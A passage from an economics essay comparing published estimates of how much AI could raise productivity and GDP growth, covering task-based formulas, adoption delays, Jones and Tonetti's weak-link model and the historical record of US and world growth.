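Their second change is the best founded. They object that 23 percent is the share that is profitable at current costs, so using it for the whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, roughly their recent pace, the share rises to about 50 percent. Acemoglu did try a fall of 10 percent a year, which raises the share to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. He thinks a faster decline is unlikely because chips are only part of the cost of using AI. That is a fair point, but it's hard to see why the share should stay at 23 percent for ten years.

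The 60 percent figure is less convincing. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which counts far more work as exposed to AI than studies of individual tasks do, and it isn't a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge how much the choice of study matters. They estimate that AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year using the lowest inputs they found in the literature and 1.24 using the highest.

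The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same ratings as Acemoglu but finds that 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, not 20 percent. The difference comes from one category, tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. The study that produced the ratings gave this category a score of 0.5 for convenience. Arnon (2025) explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly half and left the category out. Arnon includes it, which by itself doubles Acemoglu's result to 1.3 percent.

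Arnon keeps the 23 percent but assumes that the labour saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. He also spreads the gains over time by assuming that firms adopt AI about as fast as they adopted earlier digital technologies. On these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades to less than 0.04 points because most firms that can profit from AI already use it. The economy is 1.5 percent larger in 2035 and 3.7 percent larger in 2075 than it would be without AI, but after the peak fades it grows hardly any faster than before.

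Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, change the last two steps of the formula. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In a later study of seven large economies, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume a 30 percent saving and count all of it as TFP, reasoning that an agent who finishes a call sooner also frees a desk and a computer. They replace the share worth automating with the share of firms that will rely on AI in their core business by 2034, which they put at 30 to about 60 percent in the United States.

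With Acemoglu's 20 percent exposure, those two changes would give a TFP gain of 1.8 to 3.6 percent over the decade. The OECD economists also count more tasks as exposed, including 50 to 80 percent of those in finance, software and professional services. They report labour productivity, which rises faster than TFP. They estimate gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have less work in those fields and slower adoption.

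Goldman Sachs has the highest central estimate of the group. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimate that AI could automate a quarter of all work, and they expect firms eventually to automate that entire quarter. If we put 25 percent into Acemoglu's formula in place of his 4.6, TFP rises by 3.6 percent and GDP by about 6.3 percent. Goldman's own total is about 15 percent over ten years, or 1.5 points a year.

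The bank gets from 6 to 15 percent by making two assumptions that are not part of the formula. The first is that displaced workers, about 7 percent of the workforce, mostly find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. The second is that the many workers whose jobs AI changes only in part become more productive, as quickly as earlier studies found at firms using AI. The second assumption matters more, since the boost is still 1.2 percentage points a year if AI displaces nobody. But those studies mostly predate generative AI, and firms that adopt a technology early may be better run than others.

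Goldman's forecast of 1.5 points is also conditional. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, and the bank's economists said in 2023 that they were too uncertain to include the boost in their regular forecasts. The bank later published a dated forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which put the boost to US growth at 0.4 points by 2034.

The table below lists total and yearly gains separately. Where a source gives only a yearly figure for a ten-year period, the total is ten times that figure.

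| Estimate | Published | Period | Measure | Total gain in level | Points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | TFP | 0.53–0.66% | 0.05–0.07 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | GDP | 0.9–1.2% | about 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 10 years | TFP | 6.8% | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 2024 | 10 years | TFP | 2.5–6% | 0.25–0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 2025 | 10 years | Labour productivity | 4–13% | 0.4–1.3 |
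| Arnon | September 2025 | to 2035 | TFP and GDP | 1.5% | 0.15 on average, 0.2 at the peak |
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 | 10 years after half of firms adopt | Labour productivity | 15% | 1.5 (range 0.3–2.9) |
| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | undated | by 2034 | GDP | not given | 0.4 |

Most of these estimates use the same formula and the same few experiments, so they are not independent. The economist Jonathan Haskel avoids both by looking at how much firms invest in software, data and related assets, and how much such investment has added to growth in the past. He estimates that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. His US figure is within the range in the table.

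### Why organisations and laws may set the pace

The formula treats adoption as a percentage and doesn't explain how it happens. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the process into stages in his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people start using the products, and eventually people and organisations adapt their work to them. Tests of AI models measure progress at the first stage, but most of the economic gain comes at the last.

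Adapting is slow partly because it's expensive. A firm that buys AI tools has to retrain staff, reorganise departments and check the new results against the old ones. Its productivity may fall before it rises. Acemoglu cites work predicting that digital technologies bring little gain for at least 20 years after they arrive. He also points out that small and medium-sized firms do much of the work exposed to AI and tend to adopt new tools late.

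Law and liability cause further delays. A hospital may be liable if its software recommends the wrong treatment, so managers have good reason to keep a doctor checking every recommendation even when the software is usually right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that failed when hospitals used it.

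The International Monetary Fund estimates, according to Cunningham, that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together cut Europe's gains from AI by more than 30 percent. The estimate assumes that the rules halve what AI can do in the work they cover. A cut of 30 percent is small compared with the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, but rules that kept a person in charge of every decision could reduce the gains much more.

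Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the most recent version of this argument. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI and public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

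This argument is harder to dismiss than Acemoglu's because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. Even if AI can prove famous theorems, hospitals may take years to change their procedures to use it. Kapoor and colleagues give no growth figure, but a simple calculation shows how much delay could matter. Suppose AI will eventually make output per person ten times what it would otherwise have been. If that takes 25 years, it adds 9.6 percentage points to annual growth. If it takes 50 years, it adds 4.7 points, and if it takes a century, only 2.3. So AI could transform the economy without growth ever reaching 10 percent.

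But institutions can change too. Kapoor and colleagues argue that bottlenecks shouldn't end the discussion, and ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing and how regulators might work differently. Slow adoption is thus partly a political choice, and a government determined to raise growth could remove some of the delays.

### What the low estimates may miss

Most of the inputs describe AI that is now out of date. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programming experiment used a version of Copilot built on GPT-3. In 2023 the Goldman economists assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, such as working out the interest cost of financing a building. They also considered a scenario in which AI handles tasks up to level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. The models of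 late 2026 are probably closer to level 6 than to level 4 on this kind of desk work, so the higher scenario now deserves more weight than it got in 2023. Even so, that scenario adds only 2.9 points a year to US labour productivity growth, raising it from about 1.5 percent to 4.4.

Newer data have raised the estimates, but not beyond that range. A blog post, *AI Economics* (2026), reports that applying the same framework to Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models gives 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Anthropic sells Claude, and people presumably use it most where it helps most, so these estimates may be too high for the economy as a whole.

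Better AI can raise the savings on a task to at most 100 percent of its cost. Even if AI did all the work in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of GDP at no cost, TFP would rise by only 2.5 percent. In this method, more capable AI makes a large difference mainly by increasing the number of tasks that it can do and that are worth automating.

A more serious objection is that the method counts only the savings from doing today's tasks more cheaply, so it leaves out new products, new kinds of jobs and faster research. Hatzius and colleagues report that 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could bring much larger gains, but he told Goldman Sachs in Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI* (2024) that such benefits are "not a law of nature".

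Research matters most for 10 percent growth, because cheaper production is a one-off gain, while the gains from faster discovery can continue. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The effects of the other two lasted longer, because the dynamo made many further inventions possible and the microscope improved research itself. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound in one respect, because it leaves out automated research.

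Acemoglu left research out on purpose. He told Goldman Sachs that he disagreed with the bank more about timing than about what AI might ultimately do. He expected few if any transformative changes within ten years, but was open to AI revolutionising science in 20 or 30, with people still in charge. The mathematical results of 2026 make that timetable look too slow for mathematics, at least. Other research may take longer. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a widening gap between work that a machine can check and work that it can't, which is close to Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks.

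Cunningham reports an estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that does include research. They suppose that AI makes people who work with information 30 percent more productive. Those people produce about 60 percent of the economy's value, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years, or about 1.8 points a year. They also assume that faster innovation adds another point a year. The total of 2.8 points would bring US productivity growth to a little over 4 percent. The contribution from innovation would have to be much larger for growth to reach 10 percent.

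The remaining reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. It can explain itself to new users and rewrite a company's old software, which earlier technologies could not do. Arnon's data offer some support. In late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, 26 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, a somewhat faster spread than that of earlier technologies. But many of those workers may have used it only occasionally, while the OECD forecasts concern firms that build AI into their main business. AI also cannot decide who pays when it makes a mistake, so it will probably shorten the technical part of adoption much more than the legal part.

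### What the inputs would have to be for 10 percent

If AI raised growth in output per person from 2 percent a year to 10 percent for a decade, output per person would end up 2.13 times as high as without AI. Extra capital would account for part of the difference. To account for the rest, using Acemoglu's capital share, total factor productivity would have to end up about 54 percent higher than without AI. His own inputs imply a gain about one eightieth as large.

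Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings, so the formula needs a correction for gains this large. If all costs fell by half, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100 percent rather than the 50 percent the formula gives. A TFP gain of 54 percent therefore requires total costs to fall by about 35 percent. Labour earns about 58 percent of income across the economy, so AI would have to save about 61 percent of all labour costs within ten years.

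| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | One way to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 85% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 85% |
| Share of all labour costs saved | 1.2% | 12% | 61% |

Other combinations would also work. If AI could do every task and all were worth automating, a cost saving of 61 percent on each would be enough. But if AI could affect only 60 percent of tasks, as Aghion and Bunel assume, even doing all of those at no cost would fall just short. These figures assume that firms keep using tasks in the same proportions. If firms could shift towards the cheaper ones, the savings needed could be somewhat smaller.

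All this would bring only ten years of 10 percent growth. A second decade would require eliminating virtually all the remaining labour costs. Long before then, the previous section's models of machine labour would fit better than this calculation, which assumes a limited supply of workers. Acemoglu and the economists who expect explosive growth therefore disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

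## The case that growth speeds up slowly because some tasks resist automation

Some economists accept that AI may eventually do nearly all work but still expect growth to rise slowly. They think the tasks that people still do will limit total output, even if AI does everything else at almost no cost. Charles Jones, who supposed 10 percent growth in his 2023 paper, now argues for this position. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and his Stanford colleague Chris Tonetti build a model to estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950 and then simulate what AI might add.

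### Weak links

A weak link is a task that production can't do without, so it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such links in 1993. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired his model, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to work, and no other part could make up for them.

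How much a weak link matters depends on how easily other tasks can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, they use more of the cheaper task but spend less on it in total, and every task is essential.

Take an economy that only makes houses and has two tasks, design and construction. At first it spends the same amount on each. AI then makes design more plentiful, while construction stays as it was. If total output starts at 1, the standard formula is

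output = (½ × design^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × construction^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ | Output if design doubles | If design rises tenfold | If design is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |

Better designs make better houses, but output is still limited by how many walls builders can put up. With σ at 0.3, ten times as much design is almost as good as an infinite amount, and neither raises output by more than 35 percent. The four rows show similar results when design only doubles, so we can learn little about σ from ordinary changes in the economy. The results differ enormously when design is unlimited, which is the case that matters for advanced AI.

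The weak link also takes a growing share of spending. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in design cuts design's share of spending from half to 9 percent. Doubling design again would add only 5 percent to output, whereas the first doubling added 33 percent. Economists call this rising share Baumol's cost disease. Nursing a patient takes about as long as it used to, but hospitals must raise wages to keep up with the rest of the economy, so nursing becomes more expensive relative to anything a machine makes. As spending shifts to such services, the economy's growth rate moves towards that of its slowest part.

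### What infinitely productive AI would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use the same arithmetic to work out what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, unlimited amounts of them remove them as a constraint, and total output rises to

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

times its old level. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would therefore make the economy only 2 percent larger.

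Their second case is far more ambitious. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Then s is one third. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 1.5 to the power 0.43, or 1.19, so doing all cognitive work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 19 percent. (The paper prints 18. Jones's published essay has 19, according to Conversable Economist.)

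| σ | Gain in GDP from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 0.75, GDP more than triples. Spread over 16 years, that would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. If σ is 0.3, the same automation over the same period would raise growth only to about 3.1 percent. So even people who agree on exactly what AI will be able to do could disagree about whether growth will reach 10 percent.

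Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily tasks replace one another, at 0.3. They have no direct estimate of it, so they rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers. They cite a review of many such studies by Gechert and colleagues, which puts the figure at 0.3, and two other recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all of these as upper limits for σ because machines also replace workers over time by taking over new tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. This reasoning supports a value well below 1, but not 0.3 in particular. If σ were as high as 0.7, the gain from infinite cognitive work would be 158 percent.

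The 19 percent calculation also assumes that the displaced workers, who earned half of all wages, stop contributing. If they made up half the workforce, moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of 48 percent, even without extra machines. That is close to the 50 percent that the last section's method gives when a third of all costs disappear. Accountants won't quickly become good electricians, but 48 percent is probably the better guide over 20 or 30 years, as young people choose different careers.

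The same difference explains part of the disagreement between Jones and the economists who expect explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises 100-fold when nine tenths of tasks are automated and σ is 0.5, but this assumes that all workers move into the remaining tenth. If the displaced workers did nothing, output would rise only tenfold. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their full simulations, so the slow growth in those simulations has other causes.

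### How much past growth came from automation

The simulations depend on an account of past growth, which Jones and Tonetti base mostly on official US data on output, capital, labour and pay. The data cover the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 tasks that people could in principle do and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tyres to cars. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines did at dates about ten years apart. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7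 percent of the tasks people still did.

In this model, automating a task saves nothing at first, because firms switch as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a person. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be little better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

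To infer the size of this gain, they start with output per worker, which grew 2.3 percent a year after adjusting for labour's share of income. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, and with σ at 0.3 that alone would account for growth of 2.4 percent a year (1.7 ÷ 0.7). That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at what they do, so machines must account for all the growth in TFP, which averaged 1.2 percent a year. Since capital earned only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

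Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are good at things people find hard, such as chess, but bad at things people find easy, such as walking. If the assumption is right, 3.6 points is a minimum.

They then work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared, because factories would have done the same few tasks ever more cheaply while everything that still needed people held back output. The loss is smaller for individual industries, from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles, mainly because most of those calculations stop automation in 1987 and leave less time for the loss to build up.

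Here is how the results for private business change with the assumptions:

| Assumption | How much faster machines improve than people | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast as ChatGPT estimated | 0.1 points a year | not given |

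A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti emphasise that even with σ at 0.1, stopping automation would have eliminated more than half of the growth. The last row is more worrying, because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines may have improved hardly any faster than people, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. As of March, they still planned to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. It seems likely that automation drove much of past growth, but the 87 percent figure is only as reliable as ChatGPT's knowledge of how people made things in 1950.

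### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research as well as production. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much more productive and people slightly more so. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research, a loop Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. They assume that ideas get harder to find, as in the theory behind the optimists' case, and that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection".

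In their first simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent in 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth is 4.2 percent at the start, 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. It then accelerates so sharply that income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop describing the economy before then.

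These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026, and the authors have since revised them. Jones showed newer ones in slides on 1 May:

| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues: extra income per person in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| Machines improve as computers did: growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

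Bayesian Investor, whose July post cites the 13 percent, reports that the later version of the model uses a σ of 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti presumably changed other inputs too. In the January draft, the extra income in 2060 was 19 percent. The fast case's figure for 2040 changed by more than three percentage points between March and May, so it can't show whether growth will reach 10 percent by then.

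A larger problem with the fast simulation is that it was wrong from its first year. It starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, because machines everywhere immediately begin improving at the computer industry's pace, but actual US growth per person has stayed near 2 percent. How quickly growth rises in the simulation may be more useful than the dates. Growth takes about 20 years to go from 4.2 percent to nearly 10, so if it reached 4.2 percent in 2030, the same path would bring it close to 10 percent around 2050.

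Long-run growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third case, machines keep taking over tasks but never finish. If automation continues at its past pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February seminar, Balsinde (2026) puts the explosion about two centuries away even with full automation.

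Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the flywheel with a number they call Φ. In the third case, where machines never quite finish, growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. They estimate Φ at 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. With the population growing 1 percent a year, the steady rate is

Φ × 1% ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is 0.95, the final growth rate is 19 percent a year. Growth therefore becomes very fast even in their cautious simulation, but the economy takes far more than a century to get there. If Φ were 0.90, the final rate would be 9 percent, so a small error in Φ matters a lot this close to 1.

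They also give a rough way to calculate Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

The 3 percent is the initial growth rate of total GDP. With automation at 1.7 percent a year and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be 1.3, and automation at its historical pace would eventually make growth explode. If ChatGPT had overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, Φ would be about 0.6, far too low for growth to explode. Whether growth explodes in this third case therefore depends on the two inputs that Jones and Tonetti know least about.

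### How Jones's position has changed

In 2023 Jones assumed 10 percent growth without modelling how it might happen. In his 2026 essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he explains how growth might accelerate and why that would take time. He argues that society has to automate the "vast majority" of weak links before the large gains arrive. He points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

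Jones's slides use the example of a chain with 20 links. If AI makes 17 of them infinitely strong, the chain may be only modestly stronger, because the other three can still break. Jones still expects AI to change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He adds that the effects can be very large even if they take 30 years to arrive instead of five.

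Jones's later position makes his original trade-off less favourable to AI, because faster growth justifies less extinction risk if it takes a long time to arrive. He also argues in the essay that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. An attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by using an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system, while the benefits of the same AI may not arrive until every other link improves.

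### Whether AI could remove the weak links faster

Critics of the model mostly accept that weak links exist, but they doubt that the remaining ones will last as long as Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

One of Coey's suggestions is that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because solving them would pay best. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage. Jones himself says in his slides that such weak links are scarce and so earn high returns.

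But companies have always had this incentive. The historical data already include decades of research aimed at expensive tasks, and machines still took over only about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. Self-driving cars, for example, have developed slowly even though driving is an enormous market and many companies worked on them. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. AI may make targeted research much more effective, but the incentive alone doesn't show that it will.

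Coey also proposes treating AI workers as a separate input that companies can accumulate through investment. People are the weak link in the model partly because investment can't produce more of them. If companies could buy AI workers as easily as laptops, that limit would disappear. But copies help only with tasks that AI can already do. A million copies of an excellent AI programmer can't rewire a house. And for tasks that AI can do, the model already allows for ever more and better machines. So copying makes a large difference if one kind of AI can do nearly everything, but a much smaller one if each remaining task needs its own invention.

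That is also the main disagreement between Jones and Bayesian Investor. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots' software already learns roughly as well as people do and mostly needs more data and computing power. The blogger adds that σ stops mattering once no weak link needs a person, and that investment can relieve later bottlenecks such as energy.

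This is correct within the model, because if machines do every essential task, investment can expand all of them together and σ no longer limits growth. But by Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. Reducing that to 1 percent within five years would mean automating about 45 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with 1.7 percent in the past and about 4 percent in the computer industry. Automation could go faster than it has in the past, since a general-purpose robot could take over thousands of tasks at once, which no earlier machine could do. But the evidence for such a large jump has to come from trends in what AI can do, because no industry in Jones and Tonetti's data has automated nearly that fast.

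The historical data are also a weak guide to recent AI because they stop between 2017 and 2023. Coey suspects that AI has changed some of the numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. For example, it may help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that new ideas don't become harder to find as quickly. Jones and Tonetti's model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up mainly AI research. Davidson and colleagues separate research by sector, and their finding that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth holds if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti could accept that condition, but they expect automation to be slower.

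A last objection is that the model leaves out work that people and machines do together. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. But Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner. If AI helped a nurse look after twice as many patients, it would strengthen the weak link without replacing anyone.

Radiology shows why the distinction matters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones takes this as evidence for weak links, since radiologists do much more than read scans. The same facts are equally consistent with AI making radiologists more productive at the rest of their work, in which case the model underestimates growth. Coey concedes that suggesting such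 changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes them, and he offers no growth figures.

### What would measure σ

Jones and Tonetti's best evidence on σ is the trend in spending on computers. Computing power has become vastly more plentiful, but computers' share of income in American business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1 and nothing else changed, cheaper computing would have raised that share.

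This is good evidence that computing doesn't easily replace everything else, but a poor guide to the exact value of σ. If σ were 0.3, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would by itself cut computing's share of income to about a 25th of its earlier level. The actual share fell by less than a third, even though the price collapsed. Either computers spread to many new tasks at the same time, or σ must be much nearer 1 than 0.3. We can't tell which from computing's share of income.

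The same problem arises with AI. In an abstract reprinted by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of the intelligence businesses buy from language models has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Total spending on AI may still rise as people use it for more tasks, but that wouldn't show that σ is high.

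A cleaner test would follow a fixed set of tasks, such as translating contracts or reading scans, from before AI made them cheap until well afterwards. Suppose a task accounts for 2 percent of spending and its price falls by 90 percent. Its share should drop to about 0.4 percent if σ is 0.3, but only to about 1.1 percent if σ is 0.75. The study would have to count spending on both people and machines, because otherwise a switch from one to the other would look like a change in demand for the task.

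Researchers could also run an experiment within firms, giving AI to some randomly chosen teams for one stage of their work and measuring what the whole firm produces. If programmers wrote code five times as fast but the firm released barely more software, then testing, design or sales would be holding it back. The result would depend on how long the experiment lasted, because a firm can do little about a bottleneck in the first month but much more in five years. In the short run, a missing part can stop an entire factory, as happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Growth over several decades depends on the value of σ after firms have had time to reorganise, which is probably higher than in the short run.

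Some economists doubt that one fixed number can describe how easily AI replaces people. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, argue that AI has a bigger advantage over people where there is a lot of the same work to do, because a firm has to pay to train or adapt a model for a task before the model does any work. In their theory, these costs determine how easily AI replaces labour, and they estimate them for computer vision using an experiment in adapting models. Rajesh Narayanan and Kelley Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, also let the ease of replacing labour change as AI improves.

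Both papers are about how easily AI replaces a worker, so neither measures Jones and Tonetti's σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Even if AI could perfectly replace every radiologist, a hospital would still need someone to move the patients. Better estimates of how easily AI replaces workers would help economists estimate the other uncertain number in the model, the rate at which machines take over tasks. Economists could also check that rate without waiting for new data, by having people who know each industry's history go through the same task lists and comparing their answers with ChatGPT's.

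## What the history of economic growth says about a rate of 10 percent

The growth models in the last three sections depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so both sides also appeal to history. Economists who expect AI to change little point to the United States, where growth in income per person has stayed at about 2 percent a year since 1870 despite a series of major inventions. Those who expect much more point to world growth, which rose from almost nothing to several percent a year over thousands of years.

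### The American trend since 1870

US GDP per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Fernald and Jones (2014) put average growth at 1.95 percent a year. Growth was so steady that someone in 1929 who projected the trend of the previous 50 years forward to 1987 would have been off by only about 5 percent, despite the Great Depression and World War II.

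Output per hour worked has varied more. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, report how fast it grew in the United States and how much of that growth came from total factor productivity (TFP):

| Period | Output per hour, growth a year | Part due to TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 1.8% | 0.9 points |
| 1909–1919 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| 1919–1929 | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.5% | 1.9 |
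| 1948–1960 | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| 1960–1973 | 3.3% | 2.2 |
| 1973–1989 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 1989–2000 | 2.3% | 1.0 |

The fastest sustained growth in total factor productivity (TFP) was about 2.1 percent a year, from 1948 to 1973. Economic growth of 10 percent a year would require TFP to grow about 6.7 percent a year, roughly three times as fast.

On this record alone, 10 percent looks very unlikely. But the 2 percent trend can't always have existed. If we extend it backwards from $3,000 per person in 1870, Americans in 1720 would have lived on about $150 a year, but bare subsistence costs at least $400. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point before 1870, and a full account of history has to explain why.

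### World growth over thousands of years

*The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter, gives estimates of world population and output per person back to 5000 BCE. Multiplying the two gives total output, which grew at these rates:

| Period | Growth in total world output a year |
|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.11% |
| 1–1000 | 0.06% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.11% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.37% |
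| 1800–1900 | 1.8% |
| 1900–1950 | 2.6% |

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 percent a year. Output per person grew more slowly, at perhaps 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, 1 percent in the nineteenth century and 2 percent in the twentieth.

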